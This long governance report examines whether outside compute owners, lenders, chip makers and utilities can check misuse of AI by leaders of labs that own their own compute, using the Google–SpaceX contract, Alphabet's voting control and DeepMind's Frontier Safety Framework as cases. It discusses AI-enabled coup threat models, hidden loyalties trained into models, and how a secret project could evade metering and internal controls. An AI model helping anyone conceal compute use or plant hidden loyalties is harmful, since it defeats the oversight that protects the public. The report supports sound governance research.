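# AI developers that own their own compute: what replaces the outside compute owner as a check

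## What does an outside compute owner check, and which developers lack one?

Frontier AI developers are the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They all depend on compute, the specialized chips that train and run the models and the data centers that house those chips. Some developers rent most of their compute from another firm, the compute owner, which can in principle notice what the developer does with the machines and switch them off. At Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba and ByteDance, a single company owns both the lab and most of its compute. If the leaders of such a company used its models for their own ends, there might be no separate owner who could object.

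### Why labs need data centers, and why many rent them

Most compute goes to training, in which a model learns from a very large dataset, and inference, in which the finished model answers requests or carries out tasks. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) put a frontier training cluster at thousands to tens of thousands of chips, which had to be in one place with the techniques of the time. They estimated that a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would occupy about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report runs above that size. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public set of estimates of who owns the world's AI chips, uses the H100-equivalent as a unit, meaning the computing capacity of one H100. Google's TPUv7 chip performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100,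 so a million of them make 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

A large data center for AI can cost tens of billions of dollars and take years to build, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. Renting spreads that cost over many tenants and lets a lab get chips sooner. Anthropic had planned for tenfold annual growth in early 2026, but its revenue and usage grew at an annual rate of 80-fold, chief executive Dario Amodei said in remarks quoted in Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). The company then rented all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data center owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, and expected to get more than 220,000 chips within the month.

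The biggest companies that rent out compute are hyperscalers, the few firms that build data centers at the largest scale and together own most of the world's AI compute. The term usually covers Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, and sometimes Oracle. But according to Epoch AI, Meta has no cloud business and uses its chips for its own purposes.

### The misuse that people fear

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a few people at the top of an AI company could keep its strongest models to themselves and use them to gain power over everyone else. They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at the skills needed to seize power, such as strategic planning, persuasion, weapons design and hacking. Until now, anyone who wanted to seize power has needed soldiers to obey, officials to administer and employees to keep the money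 coming in, and any of them can refuse or warn somebody. AI systems that do the same work would remove that check.

Leaders could build AI systems that openly obey only them, or plant a hidden loyalty in systems that other institutions, even armies, later adopt. They could also gain exclusive use of capabilities that nobody else can match. Exclusive use depends most directly on compute, and it could result from a series of decisions that each look reasonable. For example, a company might withhold a model because releasing it would be dangerous, and limit which employees can use it for the same reason. The chief executive might then ask for unrestricted, unmonitored access, citing productivity or legal liability, and subordinates would find it hard to refuse. Senior figures also influence how the company allocates its chips, so they can direct more to their own projects. Once AI systems do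 most of the research, fewer human researchers will be in a position to notice.

The number of chips limits how many copies of a model can run at once, and how fast. Forethought researchers estimate that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of a system as capable as a human expert, if each copy were as efficient as the brain. A leader who wanted to use such a workforce secretly would need a good part of a data center, and the activity would show up in electricity use, network traffic and billing records. A chief executive might hide the project from colleagues, but would find it harder to hide the chips from another company that meters them and sends the bill. This is the basis for an outside-owner check, which is the ability of a separate compute owner to notice and stop misuse by a lab's leaders.

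All this is a forecast. The three authors wrote in April 2025 that it required AI far more capable than any that then existed, and they acknowledged broad disagreement over whether and when such AI would arrive. They thought the danger would be greatest if one project led alone, but still serious with several leading projects. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, on AXRP, Davidson emphasized that a group that controls powerful AI and denies it to its opponents gains an advantage in the long maneuvering by which rulers weaken courts and parliaments. He was talking about heads of state, but such unequal access would also help a company's leaders.

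### Four roles for a compute owner

Governments already enlist banks to help fight money laundering. A bank checks who its customers are, keeps records, and blocks transactions that break the rules. Heim and colleagues proposed enlisting compute owners in much the same way, and gave them four roles.

- The securer guards the building, the hardware and the network so that outsiders cannot steal a model or disrupt it.
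- The record keeper stores data on who used how much compute and when. Owners already do this in order to bill their customers, and investigators could use the records after an incident.
- The verifier actively compares a customer's statements with what the machines show. A lab might declare several small training runs, for instance, while the owner's measurements point to one large run.
- The enforcer slows down or cuts off a customer that breaks the law or the owner's terms of service.

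Security helps least against the misuse described above, because a chief executive who misuses a model doesn't need to break in. The other roles are directly relevant, but verification was largely a proposal. In 2024, Heim and colleagues discussed US rules aimed at foreign customers and suggested that the government might extend the checks to domestic labs. They were also considering rule-breaking by companies as a whole. A leader who diverts a company's compute to a private end is a narrower case and harder to recognize from outside.

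### What the owner can see

Heim and colleagues interviewed commercial compute providers and read the privacy policies of large and small providers to learn what compute owners can observe. The table summarizes their findings.

| Kind of information | Examples | What it reveals | Does the owner have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | names, payment data, internet addresses | who the customer is | Yes, though a customer can falsify much of it |
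| Billing data | type of hardware, hours of use | the most compute a customer could have used | Yes, and a customer can hardly alter it |
| Cluster measurements | power use, traffic between machines | the type and size of the workload | Yes; disguise is possible but probably slows the work |
| Machine-level measurements | how busy each chip and its memory are | the same, in finer detail | Some owners collect it |
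| Code and data | the model, the training data, the settings | what the workload actually does | No, by design |

Billing data alone allow a rough estimate of the compute that a customer consumed:

operations ≈ number of chips × peak operations per second of each chip × seconds of use × share of peak speed achieved

An owner that assumes every chip ran at full speed can calculate an upper limit on the size of any single training run by a customer on the owner's machines. A lab could split a run among several owners to stay below a reporting threshold, so Heim and colleagues wanted owners to estimate the rate of compute use as well as the total.

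The owner looks for patterns that indicate what type of workload is running. Large-scale training keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular data exchanges among them and little traffic to the internet. Researchers trained software to recognize such patterns using data from more than 3,000 workloads on a cluster at MIT, and it distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95 per cent accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubted that the figure would carry over to commercial data centers. The researchers had run most of the test workloads themselves, on few types of hardware, and nobody was trying to fool the software. A 5 per cent error rate is also high if each false alarm means a report to a regulator.

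None of these measurements shows what the work is for. An owner can see that a lab is running models on a large scale, but without the lab's code and data it has little way to tell whether they are serving customers, testing software or drafting one executive's plans. Traffic out of the data center gives a hint at most, because the output of much legitimate work never leaves the building. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and at most 27 percent of that went to serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Most of the rest paid for training, research and the company's own use of its models. A private project could go unnoticed among that much internal work. A hidden loyalty trained into a model would be even harder to find, because the owner's measurements of that training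 run would look like those of any other.

Confidential computing might narrow the gap. Some chips contain a sealed area that lets a customer prove a statement about its workload, such as that it ran a particular safety test, without revealing anything else. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated the technique for such checks in commercial use. It also depends on the customer's cooperation, and the person who decides whether the customer cooperates may have something to hide.

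### Four conditions for the check to work

An outside compute owner is a check on a lab's leaders only if it can see misuse, is able to stop it, wants to, and is independent of the person responsible.

As the table shows, an outside owner can see only part of what a developer does with its compute. The owner would probably need a tip from inside the lab, or from a government, before it could learn much from its own records. Heim and colleagues noted that an owner could act on intelligence from law enforcement as well as on its own measurements.

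Power to stop is much stronger on the technical side, where owners control the hardware and routinely revoke customers' access to it. But an owner that cannot see which model is running has to throttle or cut off the whole account, including service to the lab's paying users. Contracts can also delay a cutoff for months while misuse continues. SpaceX's agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial three months and then requires 90 days' notice to end it, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*. Musk has claimed a right to take the compute back sooner if Anthropic's AI harms humanity, but Fortune (2026) pointed out that the formal press release contained no such clause. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison presumed that Musk himself would decide what counts as harm.

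An outside compute owner's willingness to act as a check on a developer depends on its incentives, and it earns money by renting compute to that developer. Anthropic supplied about 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to a Bloomberg estimate relayed by IBTimes UK. An owner may also support a lab's leader. After OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Microsoft, the lab's main compute supplier, offered to hire him and his staff. He returned to his post within days.

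A compute owner can be a separate company and still not be independent of the developer. Heim and colleagues saw "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" where the owner and developer are one firm or close partners, since both profit from rapid progress. Such ties are common. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all its investors, customers, cloud suppliers, distributors and competitors, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. A developer that rents compute may therefore have an outside owner with mixed motives. Where one person runs both the lab and the data centers, that person controls the shutdown power meant to restrain them.

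### Who rents and who owns

A renting developer runs mostly on other firms' compute, and an integrated developer runs mostly on compute its own firm owns. A developer is "mixed" if neither clearly makes up the larger share. The classification below is based on Epoch AI's account from early 2026 and later news reports.

| Developer | Source of its compute | Class |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | renting |
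| Anthropic | mainly Amazon and Google; also Microsoft and SpaceX, with chips on direct lease to come | renting, moving toward mixed |
| Google DeepMind | Google | integrated |
| Meta | mostly its own; some from Google and CoreWeave | integrated, with a rented part |
| SpaceX (xAI) | its own Colossus data centers | integrated |
| Alibaba and ByteDance | presumably their own | integrated, on thin evidence |
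| Microsoft and Amazon (in-house labs) | presumably mostly their own | integrated |

OpenAI is the clearest example of a developer that rents its compute. Its agreements include one with Oracle worth $300 billion over five years, according to Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025).

Anthropic is harder to classify because it has begun to move from cloud services toward its own data centers and chips it leases directly. It expects to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over a decade, including about $161 billion on equipment leases connected with the chip company Broadcom, CNA reported. Neither side can cancel those leases except after a default. If Anthropic ends up operating the leased chips itself, no cloud company will meter them, and the outside-owner check will cover a smaller share of its work.

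SpaceX absorbed Musk's AI lab xAI in February 2026, according to technology blogger Martin Alderson's *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (2026). Before the merger, xAI was already the only major stand-alone AI developer that owned most of the compute it used, according to Epoch AI. SpaceX has since also begun renting out compute, with agreements worth up to $120.5 billion from Anthropic alone, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). It is training its own model, Grok-5, at Colossus II, one of the two sites where it rents capacity to Anthropic. SpaceX is therefore an outside compute owner for Anthropic, while its own lab has no outside owner.

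The label is an inference for Google DeepMind and Meta. Epoch AI wrote that labs inside larger companies "presumably" use mostly their parents' compute, and its figures track who owns chips, not who uses them. The label is even less certain for the two Chinese firms. Heim and colleagues listed both among the most notable hyperscalers in 2024, but Epoch AI pools Chinese buyers in a single category. Neither source shows how much of the two firms' AI work runs on machines they own.

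Rules that rely on compute providers to check their customers leave a gap for integrated developers. A firm that supplies compute only to its own lab has no customer in the ordinary sense, and could argue that the rules do not apply to it. Heim and colleagues wanted the same rules to cover owners that use their compute internally, such as Meta, so that no large technology company could escape them by labeling its usage "internal provisions" or by failing to name itself as a customer. An integrated developer would then have to keep the kind of records that a cloud company keeps on a customer, but its record keepers would not be independent, since they and the people who run the models would still answer to the same executives. Heim and colleagues therefore called for additional outside scrutiny in these cases.

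## Do developers that own their data centers really have no outside compute owner?

Google and Meta own most of the compute that their AI labs use, but both also rent some from other firms. Those firms can see some of what runs on the rented machines and could eventually take them back. Whether this restrains a developer's leaders depends on how much the developer needs those machines. Google's contract with SpaceX allows a rough calculation of that need, because SpaceX disclosed the main terms to the US securities regulator shortly before it sold shares to the public.

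### Google's contract with SpaceX

In June 2026 Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for computing power from October 2026 through June 2029, or about $30 billion in total, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). Google gets about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, along with ordinary processors and memory. SpaceX did not say which data center Google would use, according to HotNews.ro's *Google va plăti către SpaceX 920 de milioane de dolari pe lună*.

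A Google spokesperson called the deal "a short-term, timely agreement" to supply Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI subscription for large businesses, as reported in Engadget's *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month*. Demand for the product had been higher than Google expected, according to Techzine's *Google to pay SpaceX $920M every month for xAI compute*. If Google uses the machines as it said, they run finished models for paying customers rather than train new ones. The fee, about $11 billion a year, is also small next to the $180 billion to $190 billion in capital spending that Google forecast in April for 2026.

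Both companies can leave the contract fairly easily. SpaceX had until September 30 to provide all the GPUs. If it was still short a month later, Google could cancel at once or accept fewer GPUs for a lower fee, Virginia Business reported. After December 31, 2026, either company can end the contract on 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could take back all the machines from about the start of April 2027.

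Delivery seems to have begun before the full fee took effect. Under the contract, delivery would increase gradually through September at a reduced price. SpaceX's AI segment earned $7.56 billion in revenue in the quarter ending September 30, and Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, listed Google among the segment's customers for computing capacity. KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* also named Google as a source of revenue. Neither article reports whether all 110,000 GPUs had arrived. Musk wrote on X that Google had "expressed interest in renting more compute from us," as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Musk says Google wants to rent more computing power from SpaceX*. Google did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about this, according to Business Standard's *Google interested in renting more computing capacity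 from SpaceX*.

SpaceX could probably collect the same measurements on these machines as any other compute owner, but Google keeps ownership of its models and data under the contract. Neither Engadget's nor Techzine's report on the filing mentions a right for SpaceX to inspect Google's workloads or suspend them for misuse. The full contract may contain such a right, since cloud companies commonly reserve the right to suspend customers who break their terms of service.

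### Could SpaceX stop a frontier training run at Google?

Google owned roughly 5 million H100-equivalents of compute at the end of 2025. If each of the 110,000 rented GPUs counts as one H100, the rental adds 2.2 percent to that total. If each does the work of 2.3 H100s, as Google's own TPUv7 chip does, the rental adds 253,000 H100-equivalents, or about 5 percent.

The price suggests that the GPUs are newer than the H100. Google pays about $8,400 a month for each one. Anthropic leases more than 220,000 chips from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, or at most about $5,700 each. But Google signed later, so rising demand could also explain the difference.

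The rented capacity is large in absolute terms. Heim and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would occupy about 60,000 H100s for 90 days. The rented GPUs could finish that run in 49 days even if each were only as fast as an H100. If SpaceX gave notice on the day the run began, Google would finish it about 40 days before the notice period ended.

Google could also do the run without SpaceX. Its own 5 million H100-equivalents are more than 80 times what the run needs. Suppose the run were ten times larger and needed 600,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days. Google could still do it on its own machines if

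compute Google owns − compute it will not take from other work ≥ compute the run needs

With these numbers, the run can go ahead unless Google refuses to touch more than 4.4 million H100-equivalents, or 88 percent of its stock.

The calculation leaves out some practical limits. Google divides its compute among Google DeepMind, its other products and its cloud customers, and Epoch AI could not tell which of these uses is the largest. Taking chips from cloud customers could break contracts, and taking them from advertising would cost revenue. Google's chips are also spread over many sites, while a large training run may need closely connected machines, so the size of the largest available site matters as well as the total. A team that moved a job from Nvidia GPUs to Google's own chips would also have to adapt its software. These obstacles could delay a run that began on SpaceX's machines, but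 they would matter much less to one that Google had planned for its own data centers from the start.

Google might also struggle to rent replacements. Musk told investors in October that SpaceX had looked for outside capacity to free its own machines for training and had found none for any type of chip, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, NVDA Jump Overnight*. Musk sells compute and benefits if investors believe it is scarce, but Google's decision to rent from a competitor is also evidence of a shortage. If Google found no replacements, it would have to turn away some Gemini Enterprise customers or give them chips from another part of the company. Either choice would cost money, but neither would prevent Google's leaders from using the company's own machines as they liked.

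### Marginal and essential suppliers

A supplier is essential if the developer could not continue its main work without it, and marginal if the developer could switch to other machines at some extra cost. SpaceX is a marginal supplier to Google. Amazon and Google are probably essential to Anthropic, because they have provided most of its compute and it could not easily find as much elsewhere.

The people who run an integrated developer choose where each job runs, so a leader with something to hide would avoid machines that another company meters. At Google, a secret project that used 1 percent of the company's own compute would have 50,000 H100-equivalents, and SpaceX would not see it.

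For this reason, the share of compute that a developer rents is a poor measure of the outside-owner check. If Google had the same total of 5 million H100-equivalents but rented half of it, the half it owned would still be about 40 times what the 10<sup>26</sup>-operation run needs. Renting restrains a company's leaders only when the machines it owns are too few for their project, or too busy with work that it can't interrupt. A project that only runs an existing model may need far less compute than training a new one, so it would be harder to restrain in this way.

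SpaceX would also need a reason to act. At the full fee, Google would pay SpaceX about $2.8 billion a quarter, or 19 percent of the revenue SpaceX reported for the third quarter of 2026. A supplier would ordinarily hesitate to lose a customer that large, but Musk said SpaceX could rent out its compute "several times over." If that is true, SpaceX could replace Google quickly. A shortage of compute therefore makes a supplier's threat to cut off a customer more believable.

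Google and SpaceX are not fully independent of each other either. Google owns about 5 percent of SpaceX, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX signs $920 million per month deal with Google*, though a stake of that size does not give it control. The bigger problem is that SpaceX sells AI models that compete with Google's. If SpaceX cut off Google's compute and cited misuse, outsiders would have trouble telling whether it had acted to protect the public or to hurt a rival.

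The contract restrains SpaceX slightly as well. Its leaders can't secretly use the 110,000 GPUs that Google is paying for, because Google would notice they were missing. To take them back openly, SpaceX would have to give 90 days' notice or break the contract. But Google can watch only the machines it rents, not the rest of SpaceX's data centers.

### Meta's rentals and the Hyperion data center

Meta rents some compute from Google and from CoreWeave, a company whose main business is renting out AI chips. Epoch AI gives no size or date for either contract. If Meta's lab runs mostly on Meta's own machines, both suppliers supply little of its compute, and Google, like SpaceX, can meter part of a competitor's work and withdraw some capacity.

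Meta may be able to move compute between projects more freely than Google can, because it has no cloud business and so no outside customers waiting for its machines. Much of Meta's compute selects posts and advertisements for its users, and the company says that AI has recently helped its advertising business grow. If Meta's leaders moved chips from advertising to a private project, revenue might suffer and employees might ask questions, but there would be no cloud customers to complain.

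Other investors will own part of Hyperion, a large data center that Meta is building. Technology companies often share ownership through a joint venture or a special purpose vehicle, which is a company that exists only to hold one project. Outside investors also own part of some of the data centers that SpaceX acquired with xAI. Other data centers belong entirely to a technology company but serve as collateral for its loans. Epoch AI counts jointly owned compute as belonging to the technology company because it looks at who controls the machines rather than strict legal ownership. A company that looks integrated in such figures may therefore have partners and lenders with legal rights over its buildings.

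Those rights usually concern money and property. The table shows what is typical for each kind of outsider, though contracts differ and Hyperion's may contain other terms.

| Outsider | What it usually learns | What it can usually stop |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company that operates the machines | hours of use, power consumption, network traffic | the customer's access, after a breach of terms or a notice period |
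| Landlord that leases out only the building | rent payments, the condition of the building | the lease, if the tenant breaks it |
| Joint owner | the project's accounts and major plans | some large decisions, such as a sale or an expansion |
| Lender | financial statements, the value of the collateral | new loans; it can seize the collateral if the borrower defaults |

The most important question about Hyperion is who operates the chips. If Meta does, the co-owners may own half or more of the building and still have no measurements of the work done inside. They could negotiate for measurements in the contract, but an investor who wants steady rent has little reason to. A co-owner or lender who learned of misuse would normally need a breach of contract before it could act, and misuse of a model might not be a breach as long as Meta paid on time.

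Lenders could gain influence as developers borrow more. Analysts expect SpaceX's debt to rise from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029, according to figures quoted by Gerut. A lender could make a new loan conditional on independent audits of how the borrower uses its compute. Banks already attach conditions to loans when they fear the borrower will take risks with the bank's money. But a lender cares about repayment, and a leader who used AI to gain power might make the company more profitable. Seizing a data center would also interrupt the revenue that repays the loan.

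Responsibility can be even more divided when one cloud company rents from another. Microsoft, for example, rents some of its compute from smaller cloud firms and then rents it to its own customers. The smaller firm may control the hardware without knowing who uses it, while Microsoft knows the customer but relies on that firm to measure the machines. Unless they share information, two outside owners could provide less of a check than one.

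### Chip makers and electricity suppliers

Even a company that owns all its data centers must buy chips. Nvidia and AMD sell them to many developers, and Broadcom supplies Google's TPUs. Any of these firms could refuse to sell more, but the chips already installed would keep working. If its suppliers stopped all deliveries, Google would still have its 5 million H100-equivalents, even if it had planned to double that number within a year.

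A chip maker also knows little about how its chips are used. Epoch AI notes that the immediate buyer can be a firm that assembles servers, not the company that will use the chips, and that weeks or months may pass between delivery and the start of operation. Once the chips are running, a maker that sold them in an ordinary sale gets no usage records comparable to a cloud company's.

A supplier's refusal to sell chips could still matter, because the worst misuse that Forethought's researchers describe requires AI that did not exist when they wrote. If training or running such AI takes much more compute than a company has now, withholding chips could delay it. But the supplier would lose sales, and it would have to act before the misuse began, when it would have the least evidence. Governments can require suppliers to withhold chips. US export controls, for example, restrict which chips Chinese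 firms may buy, though those firms can also rent compute abroad.

Electricity suppliers can act on equipment that is already installed, because disconnecting a data center stops everything inside that depends on the grid. A utility also knows how much power the site draws, and a sudden rise might indicate a large new workload. But a single meter for the whole site combines the power use of every team and tenant, so it shows much less than separate measurements of each cluster would. To stop one project, the utility would have to shut down all the others too, including services for people who had done nothing wrong.

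Some data centers can also produce part of their own power. Colossus 2, a SpaceX site near Memphis, has turbines and batteries in addition to its grid connection, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute*. SpaceX's planned data center in South Texas will also generate electricity, Yeni Şafak reported. A site with enough generators could keep running its most important machines after a utility cut it off.

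Emissions rules limit how much SpaceX can use the turbines that Colossus 2 needs, which gives environmental regulators some power over the site. Local opposition can also slow construction, and Democratic candidates have increasingly called for restrictions on new data centers because of their effects on energy, water and nearby communities. Officials who enforce such rules can inspect the turbines and the water supply, but they have no reason to ask which models are running or who instructed them.

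## Who decides how Google's compute is used, and who could stop them?

Google can run almost any AI project on its own machines, so the limits on its leaders have to come mainly from inside the company. A chief executive oversees the AI lab, a board oversees the chief executive, and several groups review new models. But Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the shareholder votes and can replace the board.

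### From the lab to the founders

Google DeepMind is part of Google, whose parent is the holding company Alphabet. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, was the lab's chief executive until August 2026, when he became chairman. Google did not appoint a new chief executive for the lab. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and now reports directly to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of both Google and Alphabet, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026).

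Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the lab was losing some independence and that power was moving to Google's California headquarters. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Either way, Pichai no longer has to deal with a lab chief executive who might resist an instruction.

Pichai answers to a board of ten directors. Seven are independent, and the other three are Pichai, Page and Brin, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). The chair, former Stanford University president John Hennessy, is one of the seven. If the independent directors agreed, they would have enough votes to dismiss Pichai over the founders' objections.

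Page and Brin, the founders, together control 52.7 percent of Alphabet's votes, so they could then replace those directors. Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares carry ten, and Class C shares carry none. The 835.8 million Class B shares make up 6.9 percent of all shares but have 58.9 percent of the votes.

Under Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines*, a director needs a majority of the voting power present at the meeting. Shareholders with 91.3 percent of all votes took part in the June 2026 meeting. If Page and Brin both voted all their shares, their part of the total was

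52.7% ÷ 91.3% ≈ 58%

All directors stand for election every year, and shareholders can remove them without giving a reason. Page and Brin can therefore choose the whole board as long as they agree. Their holdings are similar in size, so if they disagreed, the other shareholders would probably decide the vote.

Some of those shareholders want every share to carry one vote. One proposal, in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, asked the board to phase this in within seven years or another period it could justify. Alphabet's board opposed a later, similar proposal in 2026, arguing that the existing structure had given the company stability and room to plan. The 2026 proposal won about 31 percent of the vote. If every Class B share voted against it, roughly nine in ten of the other votes were in favor.

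Brin also came out of retirement to work on Google's AI models, and he spends time with the team that builds Gemini, the main one. One DeepMind engineer described him to Nolan as "incredibly hands-on." He controls about a quarter of the votes and sits on the board that oversees Pichai. If Brin asked the Gemini team for special access, an employee who refused would be saying no to one of the two people who can replace the board.

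### How Google divides its chips

Google's AI lab, its cloud business and products such as Search all compete for TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. AI researcher Oren Etzioni told Bloomberg that "every TPU has three suitors" inside the company (republished in The Star as *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing*, 2026). Google Cloud had more than $460 billion of contracted work still to deliver, nearly twice as much as in the previous quarter. Google CEO Sundar Pichai acknowledged that the company was short of compute in the near term.

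Google told Bloomberg that it had a "rigorous, ongoing process" for allocating compute, but did not say who runs it. Pichai has said that leaders make sure Google DeepMind has what it needs to build cutting-edge models, because everything else at the company depends on those models. As chief executive, he has authority over the lab, the cloud business and Search, so he would presumably settle any dispute their heads could not. According to The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity*, Etzioni thinks access inside Google depends on managers' seniority, while contracts with outside customers depend on cost.

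Some researchers used to have more control over their share of Google's compute. At Google Brain, an AI lab within the company, each researcher received credits to spend on chips in an internal market, where prices rose and fell with demand. Colleagues pooled their credits or used those of teammates who were asleep or on vacation. In 2023 Google merged Brain with DeepMind, where managers had traditionally made more of the decisions.

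Google still keeps a pool of compute for individual researchers, but supply is tight whenever the company trains a large model. In 2024 one large training run led Google to pause some research projects for about a quarter, according to former researcher Andrew Dai. Another former researcher, Anna Goldie, said that at her startup she no longer had to ask "like 10 layers above me for permission." Google had offered her more compute to stay. Both left to found companies and may have reason to describe Google as bureaucratic, but The Next Web reported that Google did not dispute Bloomberg's account.

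This competition makes it hard for an ordinary researcher to divert many chips without permission, because other teams want them and managers track who has them. It restrains senior executives much less. They can openly take compute from many teams by saying that a Gemini training run comes first, as they did in 2024, and they could give the same reason for a project with a different real purpose. A secret project using 1 percent of Google's compute might look like an ordinary change in priorities.

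The head of the cloud business would have the strongest reason to object, because losing chips could mean failing to deliver what customers had ordered. Contracts with those customers also limit how fast Google's leaders can take chips back. SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* contrasts Google with Meta and SpaceX, which rent out spare capacity but keep the option to reclaim it for their own researchers. The article describes Google's approach as a commercial weakness, but that approach also protects some of Google's compute from sudden diversion. An executive could still divert compute that isn't promised to customers.

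### DeepMind's attempts at independence

DeepMind's founders worried about a single company controlling very powerful AI before Google bought DeepMind in 2014. At the time of the purchase, Google promised to set up an ethics board to oversee the use of the technology. Google never made the board's membership public, and outsiders have had no way to check whether the board restrained anyone.

DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure. They considered forms that nonprofits use, so that no single corporation would control the most sensitive research. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting the independence DeepMind wanted.

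If DeepMind had become independent, it and Google could each have checked the other. DeepMind's trustees could have refused to give Google a model, and Google could have refused to supply DeepMind with compute, much as any outside compute owner can. But the trustees would have had little leverage if DeepMind had no other source of chips or money, and Google had little reason to give up control of a lab it was paying for.

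Since then Google has drawn the lab closer, through the merger with Brain and then the change of leadership in August 2026. It has also loosened its rules on military work. In 2018, after employees protested a Pentagon contract called Project Maven, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It withdrew that pledge in February 2025. In April 2026 it signed an agreement that lets the US defense department use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose.

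More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, asked Pichai to reconsider the Pentagon agreement. Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher, argued against it inside the company for months and tried to win over Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, before resigning in June. Some DeepMind employees in London began campaigning for a union, which Google declined to recognize voluntarily. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* that Hassabis had sold DeepMind on condition that something like the Pentagon agreement would not happen.

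Common ownership alone does not explain the agreement. OpenAI rents most of its compute and signed a similar deal, while Anthropic, which also rents, refused to drop its restrictions. DeepMind's history is better evidence about whether a lab can hold its parent company to a promise. Google controlled the lab's budget, management and chips, so DeepMind had little power to make Google keep its word. Pichai can stop the lab's leaders from doing something he opposes, but they have no comparable way to stop him.

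### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) contains Google's published rules for severe AI risks. The rules depend on whether a model reaches a "critical capability level", a level of ability at which it could create a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody added safeguards. Google has set such levels for help with weapons of mass destruction, help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research. A model reaches the highest research level if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. Google also tracks some lower levels, where the possible harm is significant but not severe.

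Google tests a new frontier model against these levels before its first external release, and may run lighter tests during development. If the model reaches a critical level, staff design safeguards and write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The "appropriate governance function", as Google calls it, then decides whether it agrees. The framework's security measures keep people from stealing or altering the model, and its deployment safeguards limit harmful use, for example by monitoring requests. The table shows which protections Google requires at each stage.

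| Dangerous ability | External release | Use by Google's own staff | Further development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation | security and deployment safeguards | security only | security only |
| AI research, or evading human oversight | security and deployment safeguards | security; also deployment safeguards if the use is "high-risk" | security only |

High-risk internal use means employees using a model in ways that could enable a severe threat, such as automating AI research or building Google's security systems. If a model were good at hacking or manipulation but had not reached any level in the second row, Google would require deployment safeguards before selling access to the public, but not before an executive used it internally.

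Google explains the difference by saying that background checks, access restrictions and other baseline controls are sufficient for now against insider misuse of these abilities. Such controls can keep out an employee who has no reason to use a model, but they offer less protection against an executive who decides which employees have a reason to use it.

The rules for AI research are stricter. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that in September 2025 Google began to require safety-case reviews before some large-scale internal rollouts as well as external releases. Version 3.1 improves on this by focusing on what employees do with the model instead of how many use it, since a secret project might have only a few users. But Google also treats small, private deployments as potentially much less risky than large or public ones. That makes sense for accidents and misuse by customers, but not for a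 small group that keeps a model to itself.

Google recommends a higher security level for models that substantially speed up AI progress. This level may include controls that prevent any one person from getting access alone. If a second employee had to approve every use, an executive would need an accomplice to misuse the model. However, Google can depart from the recommended level if it judges the existing security adequate.

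Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* called the update an improvement overall but criticized its thin governance section and its reliance on internal judgment. The governance section is a single paragraph that refers to legal, compliance and safety reviews with "escalation procedures" but does not identify who makes the final decision.

### The groups that review models

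The table lists the review groups Google has described elsewhere, along with the relevant board committee. The information comes from Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, Google's *AI responsibility update 2026* (2026) and Alphabet's proxy statement.

| Group | Members | Published role |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and Safety Council | co-chairs are the lab's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and its vice president for responsibility, Helen King | evaluates research, projects and collaborations |
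| Launch Review forum | a Google DeepMind group | approves model releases |
| AGI Futures Council | senior Google managers and Alphabet directors | complements the launch reviews |
| Risk and Compliance Committee | independent Alphabet directors | oversees legal, policy, reputational and operational risks |

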